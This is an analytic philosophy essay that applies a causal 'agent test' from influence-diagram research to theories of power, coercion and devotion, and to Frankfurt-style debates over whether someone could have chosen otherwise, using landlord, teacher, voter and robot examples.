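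The agent test would find a factory owner who moves abroad when taxes rise, because he moves for the sake of his own profits. He needn't intend to influence the government, so on this point the test fits Lukes and Haglund's view. But it would miss the landlord, who may care a lot about what his tenants do. The test more easily finds a power-holder whose penalties also serve some ordinary purpose of his own than one who has no other use for them.

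### A landlord who plans ahead

The landlord's acts don't affect his utility, but his rule does, because the tenant adapts to it. Kenton and colleagues notice this route in their example, where it runs from A's rule to B's rule, then to B's choice and to A's utility. Their second and third assumptions prevent an agent from using it. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to use it and how to extend the test to cover them.

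Jørgensen and colleagues define a kind of rationality that allows it. A "first mover" chooses a rule on the assumption that other agents will respond to it as well as they can, so it needs beliefs about which other variables are agents and what those agents want. MacDermott and colleagues describe updateless agents, which also choose whole rules for their effects, and point out that one can learn those effects by randomly assigning rules, rather than acts, to similar agents. For instance, researchers could publicly assign some landlords to the rule "never raise the rent over a poster" and others to "raise it for nine posters in ten", then count the posters under each rule.

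None of these papers applies the agent test to a first mover, but we can work out the result. Suppose the landlord chooses between those two rules and picks "never" if they are equally good. As before, a poster adds 1 to the tenant's utility and a rent rise subtracts 5. The landlord picks "nine in ten", but he would pick "never" if he came to like posters. If his penalty had no effect on the tenant's utility, he would pick "never" whether he liked posters or not. Both conditions for a terminal edge hold, so the test now finds the landlord's decision and his utility.

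Unfortunately, the test also assigns the landlord to the same agent as the tenant. If a rent rise lowered the tenant's utility by only 0.5, putting up a poster would be worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 to the tenant even under the stricter rule. Neither rule would deter the tenant, so the landlord would go back to "never". The landlord's rule therefore responds to the mechanism of the tenant's utility. This response meets the first condition because the tenant's utility has no effects to cut. It also meets the second, because the landlord stops responding when his penalty has no effect.

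The landlord then appears to value the tenant's utility for its own sake, although he pays attention to it only because it affects the tenant's behavior. The experimenter's cuts don't reveal this, because they remove effects that pass through ordinary variables, and this effect passes through the tenant's rule.

The result depends on the landlord expecting the tenant to adapt even while the experimenter holds the tenant's rule fixed. If the landlord knows that the tenant's rule is fixed, he has no reason to prefer either rule, and the test misses him again.

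### Two parties with one utility

The assistance game breaks the first assumption because the human and the robot share a utility. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version in which the two players each make two decisions, but one decision each is enough to show why the test treats them as one agent. A woman who wants either tea or coffee takes out a teacup or a mug, and a robot that sees her choice makes a drink. The utility is 1 if she gets the drink she wants. Suppose the experimenter reverses the utility, so that it is 1 if she gets the wrong drink. If her rule stays fixed, the robot starts making coffee when it sees a teacup. If the robot's rule stays fixed, she starts taking out a mug when she wants tea. The utility's mechanism has a terminal edge into both rules, so Algorithm 2 assigns both decisions to one agent.

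Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is correct here and only the grouping is wrong. The same mistake is likely wherever people care about each other. For example, if a father wants his daughter to be happy, and her happiness is a variable in the model, his decisions and hers will probably be in the same group.

### Coerced and devoted compliance

A person can also come to share the aims of someone who has power over them. Suppose one version of Jones reads because he is afraid of failing, while another is so devoted to his teacher that he cares only that she gets what she wants. Both have just heard her threat, and both read. The table shows how each would respond to a change he knows about, if the teacher's rule for making threats stays the same.

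| Change | Coerced Jones | Devoted Jones |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reads | Reads |
| Failing no longer costs him anything | Doesn't read | Reads |
| The teacher now wants him not to read | Reads | Doesn't read |

In the last row, the teacher might keep making threats because the school requires it. The coerced Jones still has to avoid failing, so her change of mind makes no difference to him.

The terminal edge into the coerced Jones's rule comes from Ũ_B, the mechanism of his own utility. For the devoted Jones, it comes from Ũ_A, the mechanism of the teacher's utility, so Algorithm 2 assigns his decision to her. This assignment correctly identifies whose utility his reading serves, though it seems a mistake if we are counting people. Dahl's M can't distinguish the two cases if the devoted Jones, like the coerced one, reads only when his teacher asks him to.

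The edge doesn't show how devoted he is. Suppose a third Jones cares about his own costs but also values pleasing the teacher at w. Without a threat, he reads if reading costs him less than w. At w = 0.1 he would do her only a tiny favour, while at w = 20 he would make a large sacrifice. But a terminal edge requires a response in only one setting, and the experimenter can make reading cost nothing. Either version would then read if she wanted him to and not otherwise. Both versions have terminal edges from Ũ_A and Ũ_B, so the test puts both people's decisions and utilities in one group. To measure his devotion, we would have to find the highest cost he would accept for her sake.

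### How a person came to have an aim

Steven Lukes's claim that the powerful can shape what people want seems to describe the devoted Jones. But a teacher can also lead Jones to love the book so much that he would keep reading it even if she turned against it. The terminal edge into his rule then comes from his own utility, and his graph may match that of someone who discovered the book alone. The graph of Jones's present choices can therefore show that he follows the teacher's present wishes, but not that he acquired a taste from her.

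We can include some of this history in a larger graph. Suppose the teacher's earlier lessons shaped Jones's tastes. If we leave those lessons out but keep their influence, as we did with the slot-machine program's first round, we get an arrow from her rule to Ũ_B. This arrow isn't terminal, because Jones's utility has no effects and its mechanism therefore still responds when there is nothing further downstream. Algorithm 2 drops the arrow when it produces the game graph, which shows Jones as an agent with his own utility.

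The arrow shows only that Jones's tastes depend on what the teacher does. It would be the same whether she had given him good arguments, praised him whenever he agreed with her, or punished him for years. To distinguish education from indoctrination, we need to know which of these happened.

Lukes and Haglund describe a different kind of influence, in which powerful people shape what others believe about their own interests. They cite Thomas Frank's account of Kansas, where Republicans often presented repeal of the estate tax as a way to help small farmers. The very rich gained most from repeal, and farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed. A farmer who supports repeal to save his farm is pursuing his own aim with a false belief about how to achieve it. He might change his vote if someone convinced him of the facts, whereas the Jones who loves the book would keep reading.

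We could therefore distinguish false beliefs from altered aims by informing people and seeing whether they act differently. But the agent test assumes that everyone already knows the relevant mechanisms. To meet this requirement, an experimenter would have to correct the farmer's belief, and the test would then describe a farmer who had not been misled.

### Keeping two people apart

Kenton and colleagues suggest using sufficient recall to separate agents that share a utility. A game has sufficient recall if the arrows among each agent's own decision rules never form a cycle, so a cycle is a reason to divide a group that has been treated as one agent. In the tea example, the robot's best rule depends on the woman's, because her rule determines what a teacup means. Her best rule also depends on the robot's, because its rule determines which drink a teacup brings, and this completes a cycle.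 If a single agent made both decisions and remembered which drink it wanted, it wouldn't need to infer this from the cup, and the cycle would disappear.

This would separate the woman from the robot, but it wouldn't separate the devoted Jones from his teacher. Jones hears whether she has threatened him, so his rule doesn't depend on hers, and there is no cycle. It could also divide one person into two. Someone who puts out a cup at night to remind herself what to drink in the morning, and then forgets why she chose it, would have the same cycle as the woman and the robot.

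Studies of power usually begin with people who are already known to be separate, so a modeller can name them in advance. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* does this in its definition of ordinary multi-agent influence diagrams, which assigns every decision and utility to a particular agent. The experiments can still find the terminal edges. An edge from the teacher's utility to Jones's rule is then evidence that he has adopted her aims, instead of a reason to treat them as one agent. Naming the agents in advance gives up some of the test's appeal, since the test no longer discovers who they are, but it seems the best option when the agents are people.

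Jørgensen and colleagues treat a utility as a function instead of a node, so two agents can share one in their account. Whether those agents also form a collective agent is a separate question. However, a function without a node has no mechanism for an experimenter to change, and we need to change the teacher's wishes to find out whether Jones is devoted to her. Jørgensen and colleagues had a similar problem when they varied citizens' preferences in their pollution simulation, and they added a utility node to represent the changes.

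Naming the people in advance doesn't solve the problem of the landlord who plans ahead. His rule responds to how much a rent rise would hurt the tenant, and we might mistake this for concern. To check, we could fix the tenant's rule so that the tenant puts up a poster whatever the landlord does, and make sure the landlord knows. A landlord who cares about the tenant will still consider the tenant's losses when deciding whether to raise the rent, but one who wants only a bare window will stop considering them, because hurting the tenant no longer gets him what he wants.

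## Is passing the test the same as being able to choose otherwise?

A tenant who leaves his window bare for fear of a rent rise passes the agent test, because he would put up his poster if posters stopped leading to rent rises. "He could have chosen otherwise" can mean several things, and the test establishes only one of them, so passing it doesn't by itself show that he could have put the poster up anyway.

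### Three meanings of "otherwise"

"Being able to choose otherwise" sometimes means that B would have acted differently, or with a different probability, had A not acted. We can call this counterfactual difference, which Dahl's M is meant to measure. Sometimes it means that B was still able to do something else given what A did, which we can call open refusal. It can also mean that B would have chosen by a different rule had the consequences of B's actions been different, which we can call responsiveness to consequences.

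Four cases show that these come apart.

| Case | Counterfactual difference | Open refusal | Responsiveness to consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone rolls because A pushes it | Yes | No | No |
| Jones reads a book that he would have read anyway | No | Yes | Yes |
| A woman stays in a room because A has locked the door | Yes | No | Yes |
| A soldier halts on principle when A, a sentry, orders him to | Yes | Yes | None found |

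Jones already plans to read the book for pleasure, so the teacher's threat makes no difference to what he does. He could still leave it on the shelf, and he would if reading it got him expelled.

The woman would have gone home at six, but she can't because the door is locked. She is still as responsive as anyone else. With the door unlocked, she would stay late for double pay and leave at once if she smelled smoke. The agent test includes settings in which the door is unlocked, so the lock doesn't affect the result.

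The soldier could walk on, since nothing holds him back. An experimenter offers him money and then threatens him with prison, and he halts every time. The table has "none found" instead of "no" because some other consequence, such as the death of a friend, might make him walk on. In the formal test, suppose his utility is 1 if he obeys and 0 if he doesn't. The assumptions behind Theorem 1 let the experimenter reverse that function, and the soldier would then walk on, but nobody can reverse a real soldier's sense of duty by announcing that it has changed.

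Passing the test therefore shows responsiveness to consequences, but not that A made a difference to what B did or that B could have refused.

### Capacities and occasions

A mechanism edge into B's rule means that the rule would change under some setting of the other mechanisms. This is a capacity, and B can have it even when B can't use it. A pianist still has the ability to play the piano when there is no piano in the room. Philosophers call this a general ability and distinguish it from a specific ability, which is what someone can do in a particular situation.

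Open refusal concerns a particular situation. Suppose the teacher carries out nine threats in ten, and Jones has heard the threat and reads the book. Once we fix the model's equations and noise terms at their actual values, his choice has only one value, and nothing in the model represents another choice he was able to make.

Neither interventions nor random slips in the model represent an ability to choose otherwise. We can intervene to set Jones's choice to "don't read", but that describes what an outsider could do to the variable, not what Jones could do. We can set the stone's position in the same way. Jones also leaves the book unread one time in a hundred, but that is because he loses it, not because he refuses to read it. The lamp fails one time in a hundred too.

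Removing the slips wouldn't show that he was unable to refuse, either. An honest cashier may have a chance to steal every day and never take it.

### Frankfurt's threatened men

Many philosophers have held that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) tried to refute this principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. He was writing about responsibility rather than power, but his examples are useful here because they separate why a person made a choice from whether he had alternatives.

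Frankfurt begins with a man who decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does it. Frankfurt describes three versions of this man. The stubborn one always does what he has decided, whatever the cost, so the threat doesn't affect him. The terrified one forgets his own reasons and acts from fear alone. The sensible one would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his original reasons because they already favoured the same action. Frankfurt holds the sensible man responsible, but not the terrified one.

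The last two are hard to distinguish in a mechanised graph. If the graph includes only the earlier decision, the threat and the action, the terrified man and the sensible man follow the same rule, which is to act if they have already decided to or if someone threatens them. Both would ignore a trivial penalty. No intervention on the decision, the threat or the penalty would distinguish them, so we would have to add a variable for the motive that produced the action to represent Frankfurt's distinction.

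Someone might object that the sensible man did have an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt changes the example so that this objection no longer applies, without judging how strong it is.

### A vote that could not have gone the other way

In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants another man to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal this. He waits until the other man is about to decide. If it becomes clear that the man will decide against the action, Black will make him decide in favour and act accordingly, perhaps with a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. But the man decides in favour for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that the man is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he could not have done otherwise.

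A version in which the device acts after the choice is easier to draw. A voter chooses for or against a bill (D_B), and the machine records a vote (X). His utility (U_B) is 1 if the recorded vote matches his opinion of the bill and 0 otherwise. When the device is off, X copies D_B. When it is on, X is "for" whatever he chooses.

| Device | His opinion of the bill | His choice | Recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|
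| Off | For | For | For |
| Off | Against | Against | Against |
| On without his knowledge | For | For | For |
| On without his knowledge | Against | Against | For |

Suppose the device is on and the voter, who knows nothing about it, favours the bill. He chooses "for" and the machine records "for". The machine would have recorded "for" whatever he had chosen.

He still passes the agent test. With the device off, changing what he wants from the vote changes his choice, so there is an edge from Ũ_B to D̃_B. To check that this edge is terminal, the experimenter must cut the effect of his choice, and the device that deprives him of an alternative makes this kind of cut. The experimenter turns it on and tells him. Both options are now equally good because his choice has no effect, and a voter who settles ties consistently won't change his choice when his opinion changes. The edge is therefore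 terminal, so D_B is a decision and he is a decision-maker.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a system whose decisions a human may override, and its graph is similar. A variable for the possibly overridden action stands between each decision and the resulting state. An arrow runs from this variable's mechanism to the system's decision rule, because the system would generally be making a mistake if it ignored how overrides work. The voter's graph has the same arrow, because if he knew that the machine reversed every vote, he would choose "against" to vote for the bill.

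Frankfurt's own version is stricter, because Black ensures the decision as well as the action. We can represent this by adding a variable for the man's inclination just before he decides, which Frankfurt suggests Black might read from a twitch of the face. Black is then part of the mechanism that turns inclinations into decisions. If that mechanism doesn't adapt to consequences, the test will classify the inclination as the decision, and what we would ordinarily call the decision as a chance variable. Frankfurt says the earlier phases of making a decision are not part of the decision, so the test may have classified something that isn't a choice as the decision.

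*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply to Frankfurt, the "flicker of freedom". Black needs some sign of what the man is about to decide, and the man could have given a different sign, so he has at least a small alternative. In the graph, his inclination could have been different even with Black ready to intervene. Frankfurt accepts that it is in a way up to the man whether he acts on his own or because Black intervenes. But the action is the same in both cases, so this alternative seems too small to matter to whether Black controls the vote.

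Like the landlord who watches for posters, Black can get what he wants without acting. But the landlord's power depends on the tenant knowing his rule, while Black has power even if the man knows nothing. Suppose only 30% of voters favour the bill. A device that is always on raises the probability of a vote for the bill from 0.3 to 1, so M on rules is 0.7 whether or not the voters know about the device. The device doesn't change the votes of those who already favoured the bill.

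### If he had chosen

Kenton and colleagues cite Dennett on the intentional stance, but not Moore, Lehrer, Frankfurt or Fischer. Their test still resembles several accounts of the ability to do otherwise, and we can use the graph to see where it differs from them.

In *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore observes that we would often have acted differently if we had chosen to, and suggests that this may be all we mean when we say that we could have. For example, I could have walked a mile in twenty minutes this morning, though I didn't, because I would have done so if I had chosen to, but I could not have run two miles in five minutes even if I had chosen to.

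Moore's conditional concerns the arrow from the choice to the action, D_B → X, while the agent test concerns the arrow from the consequences to the rule for choosing, Ũ_B → D̃_B. The voter with the device on passes the agent test but does not satisfy Moore's conditional, since the machine would have recorded "for" even if he had chosen "against". Similarly, the locked door would stop the woman from leaving even if she chose to leave.

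In 1968, the philosopher Keith Lehrer objected that Moore's condition can hold even when a person is unable to make the choice. His example is a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, who is offered a bowl of them. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to. Moore had left this possibility open, because *Ethics* takes no position at that stage on whether we could ever choose an action other than the one we do choose.

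The agent test can show what would change the man's choice, but it can't separate "won't" from "can't". If he would take a sweet to save a child's life, then his choice responds to consequences, but this doesn't show that he could have taken one when nothing was at stake. If no consequence would move him, he gets the same result as the soldier who halts on principle, even though we would probably say that the soldier won't disobey and that the man can't eat the sweet.

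*Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* (Sekatskaya and Schurz, 2021) defends a conditional analysis that also requires free actions to cohere with the agent's "personality frames". This requirement might distinguish the two men if the soldier's principle is part of who he is and the other man experiences his aversion as something foreign. A mechanised graph cannot represent this difference unless the modeller adds variables for it.

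### Dispositions and reasons

A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives fragility and solubility as standard examples of dispositions. Some philosophers think abilities are like this too. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* describes the New Dispositionalists, who hold that we can have the ability to act otherwise even if determinism is true. On their view, having this ability means only that we would have acted otherwise, or were disposed to, in different circumstances.

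This seems to fit the voter well. Packing a glass in foam stops it from breaking without making it less fragile, and the device stops him from voting against the bill without changing how he makes up his mind. Kadri Vihvelin, who defends this kind of view, separates narrow abilities, which depend on what a person is like, from wide ones, which also require the means and the opportunity. The voter and the woman in the locked room keep their narrow abilities but lose their wide ones. Passing the agent test is evidence of a narrow ability.

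We also claim less when we draw a mechanism edge than when we ascribe most dispositions. A steel beam will break if something hits it hard enough, but we don't call it fragile, because fragile things break easily. A mechanism edge exists if the rule changes at even one setting, however remote. In that respect, learning that there is an edge into Jones's rule is about as informative as learning that a beam can break.

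John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account is even closer to the agent test. They look at the process that actually led to an action, which they call its mechanism, and ask how that process would respond to other reasons. For the voter, the process is his ordinary deliberation, so they leave the device out when they consider what he would have done. The test does much the same when it includes settings with the device off. But they require the process to recognise reasons in a regular, understandable pattern, not just respond once, and some of those reasons must be moral.

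Fischer and Ravizza also use the result for a different purpose, to give an account of responsibility, and they accept that the man in Frankfurt's example could not have done otherwise. Fischer had already argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that someone can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require control and still think that determinism rules responsibility out. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, responding to reasons may matter morally without giving anyone an alternative.

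Christian List tries to show that a person can have alternatives by changing the level of description. Suppose 100 different physical states all count as "Jones has heard the threat and wants to pass". In 99 of them he goes on to read, and in one he doesn't. Each physical state allows only one future, but the description of what Jones has heard and wants allows both. List argues that the second description is the relevant one when we ask what a person can do.

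The noise terms in a structural causal model play a similar role, since they stand for the details the graph leaves out. But we could describe the lamp in the same way, with 99 physical states in which pressing the switch lights it and one in which it doesn't. List rules out the lamp by requiring an agent with intentions. The agent test could help identify such an agent, but we would still need to know whether the single exception among Jones's hundred states is a refusal or a lost book.

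### If determinism is true

Incompatibilists think none of these accounts is enough. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out their argument. If determinism is true, something earlier necessitates every human action, so no one could have acted otherwise. Free will requires being able to act otherwise, so if determinism is true, no one has free will. A parallel argument about responsibility uses the principle that Frankfurt attacked, as *The Principle of Alternate Possibilities* explains.

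An incompatibilist can accept every result of the agent test. Jones would have ignored the threat if the teacher had rarely carried out her threats. But she usually did, Jones had no way to change that, and given how things were, he was bound to read. Since a program that follows fixed instructions at every step can also pass the test, the test gives us no reason to prefer either compatibilism or incompatibilism.

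But the incompatibilist's sense of "could have done otherwise" isn't much use in a theory of power. If determinism is true, nobody can refuse anything in that sense, including people whom nobody has threatened or locked up. We would still need to distinguish the woman behind the locked door from her colleague who stays late to finish a report.

Moore similarly compares a man who commits a crime with a man who catches a disease. Even if both events were inevitable, the criminal would have avoided the crime if he had chosen to, while the sick man would have caught the disease whatever he chose. Blame and punishment can therefore prevent crimes but not diseases. This reasoning depends on people adapting to consequences, which the agent test detects.

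### Advice, offers and threats

Philip Pettit's "can-do" principle says, roughly, that someone has a free choice between two actions if he can truly think of each, "I can do that." Pettit calls control over a person congenial if it leaves such thoughts true and uncongenial if it makes one of them false. Advice is congenial because the listener can follow it or ignore it, while a threat at gunpoint is uncongenial.

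An example shows how the agent test treats this distinction. B owns a car that A wants to buy. At the price on offer, selling is worth 0 to B and keeping the car is worth 1. A can change B's mind in three ways. He can point out, truthfully, that the engine is about to fail, which lowers B's estimate of the value of keeping the car by 3. He can raise his offer enough to make selling worth 3 more to B. Or he can pull out a gun and say he will shoot if B refuses. B thinks there is a 0.9 chance that A would shoot him if he refused, and rates being shot as a loss of 1,000.

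| What A does | B's value for selling | B's value for keeping | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| Gives advice | 0 | −2 | Sell |
| Raises the offer | 3 | 1 | Sell |
| Threatens to shoot | 0 | −899 | Sell |

M is 1 for the advice, the offer and the threat. B's choice is a decision in every row, because he would choose differently if the consequences were different enough. The result would be the same if A were lying and nothing were wrong with the engine.

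To draw Pettit's line, we have to ask what A did to each option. The offer makes selling the car better and leaves keeping it as it was. The advice changes B's opinion of keeping the car but not what would happen if B kept it. The threat makes keeping the car far worse than it would have been without A. These comparisons require the payoffs and a baseline, which the agent test doesn't use.

Whether the gun leaves B able to refuse also depends on how we describe refusing, so two people can agree on every fact about the robbery and still disagree about whether B could refuse. Moen describes a "pure negative" view of freedom, associated with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, on which a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents it. If the action is "keep the car", A hasn't prevented it, because B can still say no and hope that A is bluffing. But before the robbery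 B could keep the car without being shot at, and A has taken that option away. The can-do principle seems to concern this safer option.

### How far would the consequences have to change?

We could make the test local by holding the other mechanisms at their actual values and asking how far the consequences would have to change before B's choice changed. This would give a margin, whereas the original test looks for a response at any setting and gives a yes or a no.

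Reading lowers Jones's utility by 1, and q is the chance that the teacher carries out her threat. If failing would lower his utility by 10, he stops reading when q falls below 0.1. If failing would lower it by 1,000, he stops only when q falls below 0.001. The actual q is 0.9, and we can express the margin between it and these thresholds in several ways.

| Cost of failing | Jones stops reading below | Fall in q needed | Expected penalty divided by cost of reading | Expected loss from refusing |
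|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | q = 0.1 | 0.8 | 9 | 7.84 |
| 1,000 | q = 0.001 | 0.899 | 900 | 881.02 |

The last column takes his slips into account. The fall in q is a poor measure because it hardly changes when the penalty becomes a hundred times worse. The ratio and the expected loss both show that the larger threat is much harder to outweigh.

The local version also distinguishes Jones from the woman behind the locked door. While the door stays locked, no bonus or penalty would get her outside, so there is no margin to measure. The original test does not distinguish them because it includes settings in which the door is open.

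The margin measures how much B would lose by refusing, judged by B's own preferences. We have several reasons not to treat it as a general measure of how hard it is to refuse.

B prefers selling the car by a margin of 2 after either the advice or the offer. The margin would also have been 2 if A had threatened him with a guaranteed fine worth 3, so the margin doesn't distinguish pressure from persuasion. It can also be large when no other person is involved. A mother whose child has a dangerous fever would need an enormous reason not to go to the hospital, even if nobody threatened her. To attribute any of the margin to A, we would have to compare it with the margin when A does nothing.

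The margin can also be small when both options are terrible. Suppose a robber demands a sick man's medicine. Handing it over has an expected loss of 898 for the man, and refusing has an expected loss of 899. The margin is only 1, much smaller than for Jones and his book, because complying is nearly as bad as refusing.

A different weakness of the ratio is that it ignores the stakes. If Jones's only task were to pick up a pen, with a disutility of 0.001, and the penalty were a stern look, with a disutility of 0.01, the ratio at q = 0.9 would be 9, the same as when the penalty was failing the course. The expected loss does reflect the stakes, but comparing it between two people requires a common utility scale, which an experimenter doesn't get from watching their choices.

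All these figures also assume that B decides by calculating. Frankfurt's terrified man might be unable to resist a threat that a calmer person would dismiss. His difficulty comes from the effect of fear on his thinking, so a margin computed from the penalty and its probability would not measure it.

### Does power require open refusal?

Dahl requires only that A change the probability of what B does. His measure of power, M, is highest when A always gets B to do something that B would otherwise never do. B never refuses then, but M does not measure whether B could refuse.

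Bachrach and Baratz separate power from force by requiring that B have a choice. B must be able to refuse even when there is no chance that he will, because otherwise A would lose his power as soon as his threats became perfectly reliable. Moore's conditional provides a sense in which B can. If we set Jones's choice to "don't read", he doesn't read, so the threat leaves refusal open. The lock is force because, if we set the woman's choice to "leave", she tries the handle but stays where she is.

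We can make this check with an object-level intervention at the actual setting. It adds something that the agent test leaves out, but it doesn't answer Lehrer's objection. Suppose A gets a man to run out of a room by carrying in a bowl of red sweets, which the man can't bear. He would have stayed if he had chosen to, so on Moore's conditional this is power. Yet he didn't weigh staying against leaving, and the bowl worked on him almost as a shove would. Bachrach and Baratz would probably want to call this force, but they would need a stronger sense of choice than the conditional provides.

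People who count force as a kind of power don't require that the person be able to refuse. For them, the guard who locks the tenth door has at least as much power over the prisoner as he had when he was threatening to shoot. They do need to explain why locking a woman in a room is power over her while switching on a lamp isn't power over the lamp. The agent test is more useful here, because the woman has a rule for choosing that responds to consequences and the lamp doesn't. The test describes her general capacity rather than what she can do on a particular occasion, but that no longer matters, since the lock leaves the capacity intact.

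The same reasoning applies if A carries B out of a room while B is asleep. B would respond to consequences if he were awake and knew about them, so A would have power over him in the same sense. Anyone who finds this too broad could add a requirement that B be awake, or that B want something A's action prevents.
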